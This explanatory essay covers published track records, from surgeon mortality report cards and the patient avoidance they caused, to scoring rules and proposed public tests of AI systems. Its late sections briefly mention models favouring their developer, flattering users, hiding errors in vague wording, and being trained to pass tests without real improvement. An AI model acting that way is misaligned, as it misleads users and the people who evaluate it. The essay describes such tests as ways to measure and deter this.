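New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The two states adjusted the rates for risk by comparing deaths with the number a statistical model predicted for similar patients. Supporters hoped patients would find the best surgeons and the other surgeons would improve.

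But a surgeon can also lower her death rate by turning away patients who are likely to die. Records of operations can't reveal this, since those patients never appear in them. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) therefore also followed elderly heart-attack patients, whom surgeons can't select because they usually arrive at the nearest hospital as emergencies. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with changes in other states.

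After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% healthier than before, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, but heart-attack patients as a whole were no healthier. Bypass surgery became more common, but only among the healthier patients. Among the sicker ones, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points from 9.4%, and second heart attacks became more common. Deaths among them rose clearly in only one of two versions of the analysis. One benefit was that sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards had done more harm than good.

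That conclusion assumes nothing else changed the care of heart patients in those two states at the same time. The shift towards healthier patients remained when the researchers compared the two states only with nearby New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland, although some other estimates became less certain.

*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state published results for bypass operations but not for torn aorta repairs.

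### Why risk adjustment didn't prevent this

If the adjustment were perfect, a surgeon would lose nothing on average by accepting a very sick patient, because the model would account for the higher risk. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why the surgeon may still refuse.

First, the surgeon has information that the model lacks. Suppose she operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and ten others. The model puts the risk for each of those ten at 5%, but she can see that it is 15%.

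| | Deaths the model expects | Deaths to expect in fact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 patients | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.43 |
| Refuses the ten | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.00 |

She is equally skilled in both rows, but accepting the ten makes her look 43% worse than expected. The model is also a kind of adviser here, and it is badly calibrated for the hardest cases. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* cites a real example, an analysis in which a widely used European risk score was poorly calibrated for emergency heart surgery.

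The second reason applies to weak surgeons. If skill matters most for very sick patients, a weak surgeon who treats only healthy ones will get results close to a good surgeon's. The third reason is fear of bad luck. Even with a model that is right on average, results vary more for sick patients. A few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation, while a few lucky survivals do much less to improve one. This fear is reasonable given how few operations most surgeons perform.

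New York later removed some of the hardest cases from its published figures. From 2006, its reports of deaths after procedures to open blocked heart arteries excluded heart-attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. McCabe and colleagues compared New York with four other states, using data on 45,977 such patients, NEJM Journal Watch reports. After the change, patients became 28% more likely to have the procedure in New York and 9% more likely in the other states, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). Deaths in hospital also fell faster in New York. So publication had probably kept some patients from a treatment they needed. Even after the change, New York's doctors used the procedure less often than doctors in the other states.

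If a hospital's track record excludes some types of cases, readers learn nothing about how well the hospital treats those patients. Excluding them also gives doctors a reason to put borderline patients into the excluded category.

### Bowel surgeons in England

The best evidence against the American findings comes from bowel cancer surgery in England, where publication of named surgeons' results began in June 2013. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) covered 111,431 people diagnosed between 2011 and 2015. It included people who had no operation, so it could have detected surgeons turning patients away.

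| | Before publication | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Operations recorded as urgent or emergency, which were not published | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Predicted deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of urgent or emergency surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% |

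There is no sign here that surgeons avoided risky patients or relabelled planned operations as urgent. Deaths after planned surgery fell faster than the existing trend, while deaths after emergency surgery, which the publication scheme didn't cover, stayed about the same. A general improvement in hospitals is therefore a less likely explanation. But publication may not have caused the fall, because it began everywhere in England at once, leaving no region for comparison.

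The English scheme was hard to manipulate because death records came from the national statistics office, audit staff entered the clinical data, and only one of the nine variables in the risk model required judgement. Other records are easier to manipulate. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* points to a sharp rise between 2006 and 2013 in the share of British hospital deaths recorded under palliative care, which count less against the hospital. It also lists transferring patients elsewhere and changing the recorded type of operation as ways to make a hospital's results look better.

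The two bodies of evidence don't really contradict each other, because they concern different operations, health systems and decades. English surgeons may also have had less to lose, since patients there rarely shop around for a surgeon. Avoidance is a risk of publishing scores, and its size depends on the design.

A record must also predict performance. Sandhu and colleagues found that the published results of 67 New York hospitals for artery-opening procedures were unhelpful for identifying high-quality care, according to Cardiovascular Business. If so, patients who relied on the results were choosing based on random variation, and doctors who avoided risky cases were protecting a number that was a poor measure of their care.

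An adviser can decline a question, much as a doctor can refuse a patient. This is often harmless or even useful, because someone else may know the answer. It becomes harmful when advisers avoid the questions people most need help with.

### What a scoring rule rewards

Sources can also respond by exaggerating, and here the choice of score makes a large difference. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure of an event, and her penalty is simply the gap between her stated probability and the outcome. If she says 70%, she can expect a penalty of

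0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, and her score is the gap between the probability she states and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. She can expect 0.42 if she says 70% but 0.30 if she says 100%, so this score rewards her for claiming a certainty she doesn't have. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score removes that reward by squaring the gap. Saying 100% instead of 70% then lowers her score by 0.09 if the event happens but raises it by 0.51 if it doesn't. Her expected score is now 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

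A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster her best expected score on a question when she reports what she really believes, but it doesn't stop her from choosing her questions. Under the Brier rule, an honest forecast receives an average penalty of 0.21 for an event she is 70% sure of and only 0.05 for one she is 95% sure of. She can therefore improve her score by skipping questions she is unsure about, much as a surgeon can improve his survival rate by refusing sicker patients. Comparing her only with others who answered the same questions removes this advantage.

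Prizes for first place again reward exaggerated forecasts. Imagine 100 equally good forecasters and five independent events, each with a 60% chance of happening. If everyone says 60%, they all tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a random draw for the prize. If one forecaster instead says 100% for all five, her expected score is much worse (0.40 instead of 0.24), but there is an 8% chance that all five events happen and she wins outright. A public ranking that brings attention only to the top name has the same effect. The effect fades as the number of questions grows, which is another reason to want long records.

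The scoring rule also doesn't weight questions by importance. A forecaster who does well on 99 trivial questions and badly on the one about a war will have a good average. And if clients pay her enough for bold forecasts to outweigh the penalty to her score, she may exaggerate anyway and accept a mediocre record.

### Scoring public figures and AI systems automatically

Until recently, the labour of collecting and checking claims kept most public figures from having any scored record. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks language models could now do that work. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), published in December of that year, describes a browser tool that would show how reliable a person's past statements have been. It would work in four steps:

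1. Collect the person's public statements.
2. Pick out and date specific claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises.
3. Have a language model check the facts against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against what the person did.
4. Combine the results into a rating for each type of claim, which users can open up and recalculate by other methods.

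It might also detect patterns, such as a person who is reliable on one topic but regularly promises too much on another.

Forethought estimates that compiling a track record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person. Checking one claim might take thousands of tokens (the word fragments by which AI developers charge), and a useful record might need between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims. Checking 1,000 claims at 5,000 tokens each, for example, would cost $50 at a price of $10 per million tokens, which is a lot for one curious reader but very little for a newspaper.

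A track record of a thousand claims would easily be long enough overall. But if the claims were split evenly across 20 topics, each topic would have only 50, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 50 claims has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

The model's own errors may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose a politician's factual claims are true 95% of the time, and the model judges each claim correctly 95% of the time. Of 100 claims, it would wrongly mark about five true ones as false and correctly mark about five false ones, so half of the claims marked false would be mistakes. That share is higher for more honest people, so a human would have to check each claim marked false before anyone published the result.

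Forethought acknowledges many of these difficulties. For vague claims, it suggests a weighted average over plausible readings, which has the drawback already described. Where the truth is controversial, it would let users name the sources they trust, or mark the claim as disputed. Letting users name sources might persuade more people to install the tool, but supporters and opponents of a politician would see different records for the same speech. People who are scored might also say only dull, safe things or delete old statements, so Forethought would track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It considers the social problems harder than the technical ones. People may not care enough to use such a tool, and unreliable public figures would attack it or set up rival tools, and some would sue.

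Forethought's second design is a set of public tests for AI systems. One would score a model's stated probabilities with proper scoring rules across many subjects. Another, the "flip test", checks whether a model favours its own developer by changing only which company or ideology a position belongs to. A similar test checks for flattery by varying what the user seems to believe. A third kind extracts and checks every claim that a careful reader could attribute to an answer, so that a model can't avoid being marked wrong by using ambiguous wording.

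Forethought expects that most people will never look at the test results. The tests would mainly work through journalists and developers, and developers tend to improve what they can measure. Developers might therefore train models to pass the tests without improving the qualities the tests are meant to measure, so Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time.

Forethought's later essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that if an early but mediocre tool wins people's trust, it may keep recommending itself and become hard to displace. The essay therefore calls for tools that outsiders can audit. It is more hopeful about forecasting than about conceptual questions, because events eventually show which forecasts were right.

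These are proposals, and Forethought offers no experiment testing whether such a tool would make public figures more accurate. The surgeons' history suggests that many would first become more careful about making claims that can be checked.

### A market with bad AI systems in it

Suppliers usually know more about their product than buyers do, and they prefer to publish the flattering part. They choose favourable tests or make bad results hard to find, so buyers often have true but incomplete information. In theory, this shouldn't happen if honest disclosure is free, because the best supplier will disclose, then the second best, and buyers will assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

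In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, a 2026 paper for the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested how people decide whether to rely on AI systems when some are unreliable. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about possible skin cancers, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews, and earned money for right answers. For each decision, they could choose an answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, and participants didn't know how many.

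Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy figure for each system, but a third of the bad systems had high figures too. These high-scoring bad systems represented products that do well on a developer's test but fail elsewhere because they learned from poor data. A last group of 30 people faced one good system and nine bad ones. They saw both accuracy and data quality, which together were enough to identify the good system.

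| Bad systems among the ten | Bad choices with names only | Bad choices with accuracy shown | Random choice among high figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

The first two columns of results give the share of delegated decisions that went to a bad system, and the last shows what the accuracy figures alone would allow. Incomplete information helped a lot when good systems were common, adding about 1.2 right answers per ten decisions with three bad systems and 0.8 with six, but it brought no clear improvement with nine. With nine bad systems, even a system with a high accuracy figure had only a one in four chance of being good, and would be right about 34% of the time. People should have ignored the AI systems in that market, because they could expect to be right more than half of the time on their own.

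Accuracy figures changed which system people chose but not how often they delegated. With full information, only 7.7% of delegated decisions went to bad systems, and people got about three more answers right per ten than with names alone. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues estimate that this cost them around 20% of what they could have earned.

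The bad systems in this experiment were right only 15% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than a coin flip, so anyone who noticed could have done well by reversing their answers. A weak product in a real market is more likely to be right 70% of the time, so choosing it would do less harm, but the mistake would be harder to notice. The accuracy figures were also true as far as they went, and each participant saw them in the same form for every system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than long, complete reports. Their results support this for markets where most products are decent.

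### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a general duty to publish accuracy. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess loan applicants or job candidates. Under Articles 13 and 15, providers must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy, the metrics they used to measure it, and known circumstances that could reduce it. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias.

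None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act doesn't prescribe one set of test questions, so two providers' figures may not be comparable. An ordinary chatbot that answers questions about films or medicines is generally not a high-risk system. Its provider has to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, but this doesn't show how often the chatbot is right.

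In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider, among other things, the known or potential error rate of a scientific technique before letting an expert testify about it. The error rate is a factor rather than a requirement, so judges can admit a method whose error rate nobody has measured. A measured rate raises the same questions as any other track record, including whether the test cases were as hard as the case before the court.

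A party could try to avoid this scrutiny by presenting a machine's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would hold such evidence to the standard for expert testimony: sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application to the case. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. The proposal doesn't set a maximum error rate or require anyone to publish error rates.

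The main US rule for software that advises doctors is more about the reasons for the software's recommendations than about its results. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. Nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, revised in January 2026, explains what developers should tell doctors to meet this condition. The experiments on explanations give some reason to doubt the condition, since being able to read the reasons for a recommendation often doesn't help people notice that it is wrong.

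A separate federal rule comes closer to requiring a track record. Since January 2025, developers of certified electronic health records have had to let users see how the predictive tools they supply were tested, including measures of validity and fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing that requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.
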